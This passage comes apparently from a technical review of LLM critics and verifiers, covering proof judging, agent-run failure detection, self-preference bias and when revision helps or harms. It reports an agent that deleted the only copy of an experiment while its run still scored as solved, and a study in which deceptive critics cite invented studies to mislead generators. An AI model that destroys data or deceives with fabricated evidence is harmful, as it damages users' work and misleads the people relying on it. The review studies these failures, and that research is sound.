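GPT-4o's result also shows a weakness of the test. GPT-4o got 58.6% right when it solved the problems from scratch, so it would have scored higher by ignoring the solutions it was criticising. Because the critic writes the correction itself, the score depends on its ability to solve the problem as well as its ability to criticise. To limit this effect, the critic is prompted to keep every step before the first error. People checked 100 critiques and found that 98 followed the required procedure.

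### Proofs

Proofs are harder to judge than numerical answers because the critic has to follow the whole argument. Naik and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on proofs of olympiad-level problems that experts had already graded. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, and equals (1 + J)/2. Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% (J = 0.53) for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% (J = 0.75) for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a low reasoning setting.

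The smaller models were worse almost entirely because they accepted more flawed proofs. Their false acceptance rate was 13.3 percentage points higher on average than that of the two frontier models, while their false rejection rate differed by only 1.1 points. (Naik and colleagues call a false acceptance a "false negative", while other papers call it a "false positive".)

The researchers read some of the falsely accepted proofs and found two common patterns, which occurred in all the models. Sometimes the critic repeated the proof's invalid reasoning and endorsed it. In other cases the critic filled a gap in the proof with its own argument, then judged the proof as if it had included that argument.

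Stricter instructions reduce false acceptance. One prompt that required a strict check of every step brought the rate close to zero for most models, but it also made them reject more correct proofs, so the low rate does not show whether they found the real errors or just rejected most proofs. With this prompt, GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by as much as 27.3 points. The paper suggests that a critic working one step at a time may miss how the overall structure of a proof resolves an apparent local problem.

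To test whether critics could find the actual errors, Naik and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini mark the errors in 140 flawed proofs using reference solutions. They then searched for prompts that would lead GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, to the same errors. Together, twelve prompts found all but a handful. One used the critic's habit of filling gaps by telling it to try to repair the proof and to reject any proof that needed repair. No single prompt was enough, and even the strictest found only 108 of the errors.

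When two other open models used the same prompts, about 15% of the errors they reported did not match the marked ones. Some of these may have been other real errors in the same proofs, but a test that checked only the verdicts would have counted all of them as successes.

The prompts were too strict to use individually as judges, since they rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. A second search produced a set of twelve model calls, which accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve it. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one of the three datasets from 75.5% to 85.2%. The smaller models could apparently find many of the errors they had missed when given only a general request to grade the proof.

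Even a strong model still accepts many flawed proofs in university mathematics. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts graded proofs that five models had written for 272 advanced undergraduate and early graduate problems. Seven models then judged the same proofs. The strongest judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, accepted 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed. Overall, the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs and GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1%. Together, these three rates imply that GPT-5.2 Pro rejected about 9% of the good proofs, which gives a J of about 0.53, and that about one in six of the proofs it accepted were flawed.

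An overall pass rate can hide such errors. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, closer to the experts' rate than any other judge's. But it passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs and rejected 12.3% of the good ones, and these errors partly cancelled out in the overall rate. Llama 4 Maverick, the most lenient judge, passed 74.8% of the flawed proofs.

The direction of the errors also depends on the field. Several judges were too generous in combinatorics, where proofs often have to construct a new object, and too harsh in complex analysis, where experts accept standard steps without a written derivation. *LemmaBench* (2026), which covers research-level mathematics, also reports that model judges tend to reject proofs over imprecisions that people would consider insignificant. A threshold with acceptable error rates in one field may have quite different error rates in another.

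### Long agent runs

Agents leave a record of every thought, action and result, and the mistake that made a run fail may come dozens of steps before the end. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces Traverse, a benchmark of 1,423 such records from software issues, terminal tasks and bioinformatics analyses, some up to 200 steps long. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each failed run.

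Six frontier models then judged whether each run had failed. The paper reports their precision (the share of flagged runs that had failed) and recall (the share of failed runs that they flagged). These figures and the numbers of failed and correct runs give approximate error rates, shown here for the four proprietary models.

| Judge | Software FA | Software FR | Software J | Terminal FA | Terminal FR | Terminal J |
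|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 55% | 0.27 | 2% | 80% | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% | 48% | 0.22 | 3% | 70% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38% | 34% | 0.28 | 7% | 58% | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% | 17% | 0.15 | 8% | 51% | 0.41 |

When judging runs on software issues, GPT-5.5 rejected more than half of the correct ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 accepted about two-thirds of the failed ones. Both developers had newer models by the time the paper appeared in September 2026, so current models may do better.

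The paper's main measure, F1, makes the judges look better than this. F1 combines precision and recall, and it reached 88.2% on terminal tasks and 69.9% on software issues. Rahman and colleagues conclude that failures are much easier to detect on terminal tasks. But 541 of the 721 terminal runs had failed, so a judge that flagged every run would score 85.7%. Flagging every run on software issues would score 67.5%, and only one of the six judges scored higher. The judges did better on the bioinformatics runs, which averaged only 10 steps. On those, GPT-5.5 had an FA of 21% and an FR of 11%, for a J of 0.68, though there were only 102 runs.

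Locating the first mistake was harder still. The best judge found the exact step in 26.8% of failed runs on software issues and 32.3% on terminal tasks. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the first mistake about half the time. Human annotators agreed substantially on which step it was (a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the task is not hopelessly ambiguous.

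One difficulty is that the last step of a failed run usually looks correct on its own, as it did in 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs. A run can also pass its tests after doing serious damage. In one run, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the benchmark still scored the run as solved.

How well a critic detects errors therefore depends heavily on what it can read. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated customer support desk. Four of the fault types left the final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply still flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults. It could not have detected the faults, because its input was identical to that for the original, correct runs, which it flagged at the same rates.

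Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the flag rate on the matching correct runs from recall. This gives J for matched pairs, which was zero here. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of these four types and none of 100 correct runs. Real agent runs are much messier than this testbed, but the experiment shows that recall alone can make a critic appear to detect faults that it did not detect.

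Training can also improve error detection. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter critic, on runs with a label for every step. For failed runs, most of its reward was the share of correct steps it did not flag multiplied by the share of wrong steps it flagged. Calling every step correct therefore earned zero on this part of the reward, whereas averaging the two shares would have given it half. Scout located the first mistake in a run more accurately than the frontier judges did. Using it to choose among several attempts raised success on Terminal-Bench from 81.8% to 90.2%, and on SWE-bench Verified from 75.6% to 78.0%.

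### When critic and generator make the same mistakes

An average false acceptance rate can be misleading if the critic is worse at spotting the errors of the particular generator it works with. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes the probability that a wrong answer gets through as

Pr(W) × Pr(V | W),

where W means that the generator's answer is wrong and V that the critic accepts it. Suppose a generator is wrong 20% of the time. A critic that accepts 30% of its wrong answers lets through an error in 6% of cases. If the two share most of their misconceptions and the critic accepts 80% of the wrong answers, the figure is 16%. A critic might have the first rate on a public benchmark and the second on the generator it has to check.

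*Verification Mirage*, the medical imaging study mentioned earlier, directly tested whether models overlook their own errors. Six open vision-language models each judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, all six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. They were also poor judges in general, and on average accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

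Models mostly repeated their mistakes even when their earlier answers were hidden to keep them from favouring what they might see. In *Verification Mirage*, models answered the question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, and 79.0% of the new answers were the same as or compatible with the old ones.

A narrower check worked somewhat better. The model first identified a visual detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then described that detail without seeing either answer. The check overturned 23.9% of the false acceptances and 12.1% of the correct acceptances.

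Evidence from text tasks also favours using a different model. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. They measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. The critic in the earlier table accepted 70 of 100 answers, of which 54 were correct, so its gain is 0.77 − 0.60 = 0.17. If a generator keeps trying until the critic accepts an answer, its improvement in accuracy approaches this gain in the long run.

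Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked answers from another family, such as when a Qwen model checked a Llama model's answers. As models became better at solving problems, they accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Models also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to their own, even across families. Family is therefore only a rough guide to whether two models make the same mistakes. Lu and colleagues also counted a base model and its further-trained version as separate families.

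Strong models may gain so little from checking themselves partly because they already check their work while solving the problem, so the errors that remain are ones they have already missed. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of outputs from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Results also depend on the task. Lu and colleagues found larger gains in mathematics and logic puzzles than on questions of factual knowledge. Checking a completed Sudoku is much faster than solving it, but a critic usually needs to know a fact already in order to check it.

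A critic from another family also needs to be strong enough to find the errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own and each other's answers to hard mathematical problems. Gemini and GPT-5 were both worst at finding errors in Gemini's answers, probably because those errors were harder to find and not because Gemini favoured its own work. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest critic of the three, could not identify the stronger models' errors even though it came from a different developer.

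In QEDBench, Gonzalez and colleagues found little favouritism. After adjusting for the quality of each proof and the strictness of each judge, they found that scores changed by between −0.014 and +0.033, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the judge and the proof's writer came from the same model family. That result covers both correct and flawed proofs, whereas *Verification Mirage* looked only at wrong answers. A judge could score its own family's work fairly on average and still overlook the errors that family tends to make.

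A sensible default is to use a critic that is a different model from the generator and comparably strong, but this doesn't guarantee independent judgment. For example, two models from different developers can both rely on the same outdated document. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends directly measuring how much the critic's errors overlap with the generator's, and argues that a critic adds the most when it reads evidence the generator did not use.

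### Hard tasks and bad attempts

A critic can reach a good AUROC by recognising which tasks are easy or hard, but in a revision loop it has to tell good attempts at the same task from bad ones.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an agent that attempted two issues from the Django software project ten times each. It solved the first issue nine times and the second only once. Without using any information from the run itself, a predictor could give every attempt the failure rate of its issue, 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second.

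Ten failed and ten successful runs make 100 pairs of one failure and one success. The predictor gives the failed run the higher score in 81 pairs, gives both runs the same score in 18, and gets one wrong. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. But the 18 ties are exactly the pairs in which both runs attempted the same issue, so its AUROC on those pairs is only 0.50.

The AUROC over all 100 pairs is called pooled, and the AUROC over pairs from the same task is called within-task. If w is the share of pairs that come from the same task, then

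A_pooled = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross,

where A_cross is the AUROC over pairs from different tasks. With two issues, w is 0.18. In the large collections of agent runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, it was at most 0.00068. If a predictor there went from guessing to perfectly separating good and bad attempts at the same task, and nothing else changed, its pooled AUROC would rise by only about 0.0003.

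The table shows their results for 80,036 runs of a coding agent with three Llama 3 models. The within-task figures come from comparing only runs by the same model on the same task.

| Information used by the predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on the task, run unseen | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
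| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The predictor improved as it read more of the run, but it was still far from reliable after 20 turns. With a stronger agent model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, within-task AUROC stayed at about 0.50, which is chance level, throughout the first 20 turns. EarlyEval, a publicly released system for predicting failure, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on the same runs before the agent acted.

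*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) found a similar pattern with newer agent models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Seven models each attempted the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified once. A score based only on how many of 16 other models failed an issue had a pooled AUROC of 0.92, whereas predictors that read the runs reached about 0.62.

Each model made only one attempt per issue, so comparisons within an issue were between different models, and a predictor could do well by recognising the weaker one. Model identity alone gave an AUROC of 0.72 within issues, compared with 0.60 to 0.61 for the predictors that read the runs. When the stronger model failed and the weaker one succeeded, the predictors that read the runs scored about 0.42, worse than chance. They had apparently detected which model made the attempt rather than whether it was failing. Once issue difficulty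 and model identity were known, reading the run did not measurably improve prediction, either overall or within issues.

The two papers share an author, and neither tested a critic that writes critiques. Most of their predictors were simple statistical models reading unfinished runs. In one collection, within-task AUROC rose to 0.656 when the predictor read the whole run, and a frontier model reading finished work might do considerably better. Still, the pooled AUROC of 0.85 to 0.94 that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give for recent predictors is not evidence that a critic can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

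Knowing which tasks are hard helps in deciding where to use computing time. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed budget of two million tokens. Choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success and token use solved 162, compared with 53 when tasks were taken in turn. Stopping individual runs early was much less useful. In one set of replays, it solved additional tasks only when the predictor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a large budget or 0.93 with a smaller one. The early predictors they tested had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55. They also cite a critic that predicted failure well but lowered agents' success when its predictions triggered interventions.

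Across 17 agent models, the more capable the model, the harder it was to tell its failed runs from its successful ones. Within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. A critic tested only on a weak agent may therefore do much worse on a strong one.

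## When does acting on a critique help, and when does it do damage?

A revision can correct a wrong answer or break a correct one, and the change in overall accuracy shows only the difference between the two. A generator that fixes 40 answers and breaks 38 has the same net gain as one that fixes two and breaks none. On easier problems, where most answers are correct from the start, the first generator could easily lose accuracy. Whether to act on critiques therefore depends on how often revision fixes wrong answers, how often it breaks correct ones, and how many answers are correct beforehand.

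### The break-even condition

Subtracting the baseline p from the share correct after a revision, p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c, gives

change in success = (1 − p)c − pd.

The term (1 − p)c is the share of all answers that the revision corrects, and pd is the share that it breaks. Revision helps when (1 − p)c is larger than pd, which is the same as

p < c / (c + d), or c / d > p / (1 − p).

At p = 0.75, the correction rate must be more than 3 times the damage rate. At p = 0.95, it must be more than 19 times the damage rate. Suppose that a revision corrects 40% of wrong answers and breaks 10% of correct ones, a ratio of 4. For 1,000 answers, the results are:

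| | p = 0.75 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before revision | 250 | 50 |
| Corrected | 100 | 20 |
| Correct answers before revision | 750 | 950 |
| Broken | 75 | 95 |
| Net change | +25 | −75 |

The revision works equally well in both columns, but at p = 0.95 it has few wrong answers to correct and many more correct ones it could break. Since c cannot exceed 1, a revision that breaks more than 1 in 19 correct answers (about 5.3%) cannot help at p = 0.95.

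Revision raises accuracy when it fixes more wrong answers than it breaks correct ones, which is easier when few answers are correct to begin with. With Xie and colleagues' trained critic, revision was about twice as likely to break a correct program as to fix a wrong one, but accuracy still rose because so few programs were correct at first. At those rates, revision would help as long as fewer than about 32% of the programs were correct before it.

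The break-even point is also where accuracy settles if the generator keeps revising and c and d stay the same. With c = 0.40 and d = 0.10, it is 80%. A generator that starts at 75% rises to 77.5% after one round and then approaches 80%, while one that starts at 95% falls to 87.5%, then 83.75%, and approaches 80% from above. In general, after t rounds,

p_t = P − (1 − c − d)^t (P − p_0), where P = c / (c + d).

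Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive a formula of this form for repeated self-correction, in which accuracy approaches an upper limit. In practice the rates change from round to round, partly because the answers that are still wrong tend to be the hard ones. Xie and colleagues' generator would have reached about 22% after five rounds if the rates had stayed constant, but it reached 16.24%.

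The critic's verdicts affect both rates. If the generator revises only rejected answers, c is (1 − FA) times the correction rate among rejected wrong answers, and d is FR times the damage rate among rejected correct ones. Even a mediocre critic can help by leaving most correct answers alone. Suppose a critic with FA = 0.40 and FR = 0.10 chooses which answers to revise in the example above, and rejected answers respond to revision like the rest. Then c falls to 0.24 and d to 0.01. At p = 0.95, revision now corrects 12 answers in 1,000 and breaks 9 or 10, a small net gain instead of a net loss of 75.

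### Counting corrections and damage

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models had difficulty correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. In one test, GPT-4 got 191 of 200 GSM8K problems right, but only 183 after reviewing and revising its answers.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, worked out what these totals imply. Revision broke eight more answers than it corrected. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so revision corrected between 0 and 9 and broke between 8 and 17. That puts the damage rate between 4% and 9%, but the correction rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. At this initial accuracy, the correction rate had to be more than 21 times the damage rate for revision to produce any gain.

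Huang and colleagues also tried revising only the answers that an oracle marked as wrong. The number of correct answers rose from 191 to 195 out of 200. Because this procedure left correct answers unchanged, Reitich infers that GPT-4 corrected four of the nine wrong ones, a correction rate of 44%. If GPT-4 also corrected four without the oracle, it must have made twelve correct answers wrong to end at 183. With four corrections, revision would have improved accuracy only if it made three or fewer of the 191 correct answers wrong.

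The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work in which models successfully corrected themselves on general tasks using only feedback from a prompted model. It found that self-correction worked when reliable external feedback was available, and that large-scale fine-tuning also made it possible.

Recording each answer before and after a revision gives the exact rates at which revision helps and does damage. Reitich did this for two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, on 500 arithmetic problems. Each model first solved the problems alone, then solved them again after reading the other's worked solution. The same rates can be calculated here, although the models read solutions rather than critiques.

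| | Llama, after reading Mistral's solution | Mistral, after reading Llama's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 83.8% | 34.6% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 32 of 81 (c = 0.40) | 263 of 327 (c = 0.80) |
| Correct answers broken | 114 of 419 (d = 0.27) | 10 of 173 (d = 0.06) |
| Break-even baseline | 59% | 93% |
| Accuracy after | 67.4% | 85.2% |

Llama started well above its break-even point and lost 16.4 percentage points. Mistral started far below its own and gained 50.6 points, but this gain is less impressive than it looks because simply using Llama's answers would have scored 83.8%.

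These rates depend on the procedure and the tasks, and small changes can alter them a great deal. Reitich took 357 Python programs by Llama 3.2 that passed their unit tests and had the same model revise them. The revision broke 28 of them (7.8%). When the prompt also included material Mistral had written to help, it broke 100 (28.0%). The programs came from a set of 960 tasks, and Llama's programs for the other 603 failed. If Llama revised all 960 programs, it would have to repair more than 28 of the failing ones to increase the number that pass, or more than 100 if the prompt included Mistral's material.

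A developer who measures c and d on one kind of work also cannot assume that they hold for another. When Reitich used rates from one sample of arithmetic problems to predict accuracy on another with the same mix of difficulty levels, the average error was 0.8 percentage points. When the new sample contained only one difficulty level, the error rose to 7.1 points, or 3.8 if the rates came from problems of that level.

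Prompting a model to be more critical may not help, because it can lead the model to fix more wrong answers but also to change more correct ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, found this trade-off when they used prompts or examples to influence how models corrected themselves. Changing the format of the fine-tuning data made models better at both keeping correct answers and fixing wrong ones.

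Reitich notes that Liu and Meng independently derived the same break-even condition in 2026, and that in their experiments, which included proprietary models, revisions also both corrected errors and introduced new ones.

Some published figures could be mistaken for damage rates. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93.28% of answers were no worse after revision. GPT-5 judged this by scoring the original and revised answers against a single criterion, such as clarity or numerical correctness. The figure includes both good and bad originals, so it does not show how many correct answers became wrong. An answer that improved on one criterion may also have got worse on another.

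### One critic, three agents

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested a critic that interrupts agents while they work. The critic was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, fine-tuned on 7,636 steps from agent runs to predict whether a run would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks that were not in its training data.

The critic monitored three open models, Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1, on three benchmarks. HotPotQA's questions require facts from several sources, GAIA's general-assistant tasks involve web browsing and other tools, and ALFWorld's tasks are chores in a simulated home. The critic had no training on ALFWorld.

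The system intervened when the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, up to a limit of three times per run. In the "rollback" version, it undid the agent's latest action and let the agent try again. In the "warning" version, it let the action stand but told the agent that the action might lead to failure and that it should reconsider. Vasudev and colleagues tested each version with both raw and calibrated scores. The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over repeated runs.

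| Benchmark | Agent | No critic | Best of four | Worst of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
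| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

No version of the critic improved any agent's results on HotPotQA or GAIA. MiniMax lost about 26 points on HotPotQA even with the better versions, while GLM lost between 0 and about 4. On ALFWorld, Qwen gained 2.8 points with warnings based on raw scores.

The losses for MiniMax are far too large to be due to chance, but the gain on ALFWorld is less certain. Its p-value was 0.014, slightly above the 0.0125 that the study's correction for testing four versions would require, unless the reported value is already corrected. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as evidence of the effect's direction, not its size.

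### Why the same critic helped and harmed

The break-even condition explains how the critic could hurt Qwen on HotPotQA and help it on ALFWorld. (Vasudev and colleagues write the condition as p > d/(r + d), where p is the failure rate and r is the correction rate.) In one run through the 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen answered 58 correctly without the critic. With the critic, 7 of the 42 failures became successes (c = 0.17) and 11 of the 58 successes became failures (d = 0.19). Qwen's baseline of 58% was above the break-even point of 47%, so using the critic led to a net loss of four answers.

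In a trial on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the critic's feedback rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed (c ≈ 0.12) and ruined about 56% of those that would have succeeded (d ≈ 0.56). Both rates were worse than on HotPotQA. The agent still gained 4.7 points overall because only 10.7% of runs would have succeeded without the feedback, which is below the break-even baseline of 18%.

A high failure rate does not guarantee that intervening will help. Vasudev and colleagues also had Qwen write patches for software issues in a single attempt, without tools or debugging, and it failed on 90% of the issues. Warnings left the success rate unchanged, and rollback lowered it by 2.2 points, which is within the noise. Intervening could gain almost nothing here, so c and the break-even baseline are both close to zero.

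On HotPotQA, all the observed harm came from interventions in the agent's first two steps, when it already had the correct answer. One question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. Qwen had the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic intervened at the first step and the agent began to search. The search led to another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax failed to answer 3.3% of the HotPotQA questions without the critic and 46.1% with it.

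Allowing the critic to intervene only after step 5 reduced the harm on HotPotQA, where Qwen's success rate was 53.0%, compared with 51.0% when the critic could intervene at any time. On ALFWorld, however, late rollbacks lowered success from 5.8% to 4.3%, and late warnings left it unchanged. Early interventions, which did the damage on HotPotQA, apparently produced the gains on ALFWorld.

An intervention can also do harm when the critic has correctly spotted an error, because agents often correct their own errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,403 errors made by agents using websites and desktop applications. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps. One agent looking for a flight typed the departure city into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake at the next step and later returned to the airline's site.

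Recovery rates ranged from 33% to 66% across the four agents, although they did not all do the same tasks. The runs had no outside interventions, so the data do not show how often an intervention would have interrupted a recovery. Duan and colleagues propose training a model to predict which errors the agent will fix on its own, so that the system intervenes only on the others.

### Calibration and a better critic

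Vasudev and colleagues calibrated the critic by temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each prediction by a constant T, chosen to fit the outcomes in a validation set. If T is above 1, every predicted probability moves closer to 50%. Temperature scaling leaves AUROC unchanged.

With a fixed threshold of 60%, calibration mainly reduced the number of interventions. A calibrated score exceeds 60% only if the log-odds of the raw score exceed 0.405T, where T is the temperature used for calibration. For GLM, T was 8.81, so the critic intervened only when its raw score was above about 97%, and interventions fell by 71%, from 2.50 to 0.73 per task. For Qwen, T was 2.27, the equivalent raw threshold was 72%, and interventions fell by 26%. For MiniMax, T was 1.05, so the threshold barely changed and interventions fell by 3%.

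Intervening less often did not reliably help. On HotPotQA, rollback with calibrated scores did slightly better than with raw scores for Qwen (54.7% against 53.3%) and slightly worse for GLM (68.7% against 70.3%). On ALFWorld, Qwen did better with raw scores, which led to more interventions. All these differences are small enough to be noise. Vasudev and colleagues also tried thresholds from 40% to 90% for Qwen on HotPotQA, and none matched the agent's success rate without the critic.

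They conclude that the agent's reaction to interventions matters more than the critic's accuracy. Their best evidence is an estimate for a perfect critic that rolls back only runs that would otherwise fail. On HotPotQA, success would rise by 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Such a critic never disturbs a successful run, so the gains are small because rollbacks rarely rescue failing runs.

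But the critic's AUROC of 0.94 probably overstates how well it judged live runs. In the run of 100 HotPotQA questions described above, it intervened three times on 78 of them. Qwen could solve 58 of the 100 alone, so at least 36 of those 78 were questions it could solve without the critic. Intervening at random, at the same rate as the critic, gave a success rate of 49.0%, close to the critic's 51.0%. The AUROC may largely measure how well the critic recognised difficult tasks, since each step's label was the outcome of the whole run and the test set had only 21 tasks.

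More detailed feedback had mixed effects. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation to replace the standard warning, Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached without a critic. MiniMax's success rate fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Training a 14-billion-parameter critic on the same data did not raise AUROC.

Some of the study's figures conflict. Across HotPotQA and GAIA, Vasudev and colleagues count 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM, which would be a clear net gain, yet its success rate did not rise on either benchmark. They also report 7.3 disruptions per recovery for MiniMax, but their table lists 62 disruptions and 61 recoveries. The success rates still give a minimum for the damage. MiniMax fell from 64 to 38 successes in 100, so it lost at least 26 of the 64 runs that it would have completed successfully, or about 41%.

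### Testing on a small sample first

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running about 50 to 100 tasks with and without the critic before deploying it. The developer estimates c, d and the baseline from these runs, then deploys the critic only if the baseline is below break-even by a safe margin. In the ALFWorld trial, the estimates correctly predicted that the critic would help on the full set of tasks.

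Fifty tasks give only a rough estimate of the damage rate. The ALFWorld figures are consistent with three runs of the 50 tasks in which 16 attempts succeeded without the critic and 9 of those failed with it, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 77%. The decision would be the same at either extreme, because the break-even baseline would still be at least 13% if c were 0.12. But the trial overestimated the gain from rollback, which was 4.7 points on the 50 tasks and at most 2.1 on all 202.

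The test is least informative for the most successful agents. If an agent solves 95% of tasks, a trial of 50 tasks contains only two or three failures from which to estimate the correction rate c. The damage rate is then more useful. No correction rate can make up for a damage rate above 5.3%, so three broken runs among about 47 successes would already suggest that the critic should not intervene.

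### Generators that don't use good feedback

The correction rate also depends on whether the generator can use a critique. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the feedback as good as they could. GPT-4.1 mini wrote it with access to the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. A filter removed the final answer if the feedback revealed it. The generator had up to ten attempts and saw its earlier answers and all the feedback.

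Only wrong answers went back for revision, so the damage rate was zero by design and accuracy could not fall. Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below what the generators would have reached if they had used all the correct feedback. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the best models finished 15–25% below that level. The generators included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several Llama models, all now old.

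Llama 4 Maverick did better with detailed feedback than when told only that its answer was wrong. It solved 73.3% of AIME problems with detailed feedback and about 47% without it. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it solved 96.5% and about 86%. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt. But Jiang and colleagues found that on multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options even after being told these were wrong.

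They then examined the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, had not solved after ten attempts. A model sorted these failures into categories, and human annotators agreed with it on 96% of the cases they checked. On the four tasks reported, the generator's failure to use clear and accurate feedback accounted for 62.8% to 100% of the unsolved problems, and poor feedback accounted for at most 30.8%.

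Jiang and colleagues call this "feedback resistance", but the generator may sometimes understand the feedback but be unable to carry it out. On an unfamiliar form of multiplication that they invented, no model exceeded 20% accuracy after ten attempts. They found no link between resistance and the model's initial confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Drawing 25 new answers each round and discarding those already known to be wrong helped, but did not close the gap.

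Whether a model corrects an error can depend on who appears to have made it. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that Tsui tested 14 open models in 2025. The models could correct errors that the prompt attributed to a user or a tool, but on average failed to correct 64.5% of the same errors in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" reduced that failure rate by 89.3%, so the models were apparently able to correct many of the errors they had left in place.

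### Generators that give up correct answers

A generator that follows critiques too readily will also follow false ones. *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* (Ming, Ke and colleagues, 2025) tested this with critics that objected to every answer, right or wrong, and so had a J of zero. The generators were told to assess the feedback and revise only when a change was warranted.

In one version, the critic supported its objections with invented studies and statistics. Ming and colleagues report accuracies and correction rates from which the damage rates can be calculated for GPT-4o and for o4-mini, a model trained to reason before answering.

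| Questions | Generator | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | c | d | Break-even baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | GPT-4o | 87.1% | 39.8% | 66% | 64% | 51% |
| | o4-mini | 91.3% | 88.3% | 44% | 7% | 85% |
| ARC-Challenge | GPT-4o | 96.5% | 54.6% | 58% | 46% | 56% |
| | o4-mini | 97.6% | 95.4% | 34% | 3% | 92% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o | 44.1% | 33.9% | 31% | 63% | 33% |
| | o4-mini | 68.7% | 67.7% | 32% | 16% | 67% |

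WinoGrande questions have two options, so switching an answer always changes whether it is correct. GPT-4o switched on 66% of the questions it had got wrong and 64% of those it had got right, so it showed almost no ability to tell which objections were justified. o4-mini switched on 44% and 7%, respectively. Since the critic's verdicts were uninformative, o4-mini must have relied on its own judgment about when to switch.

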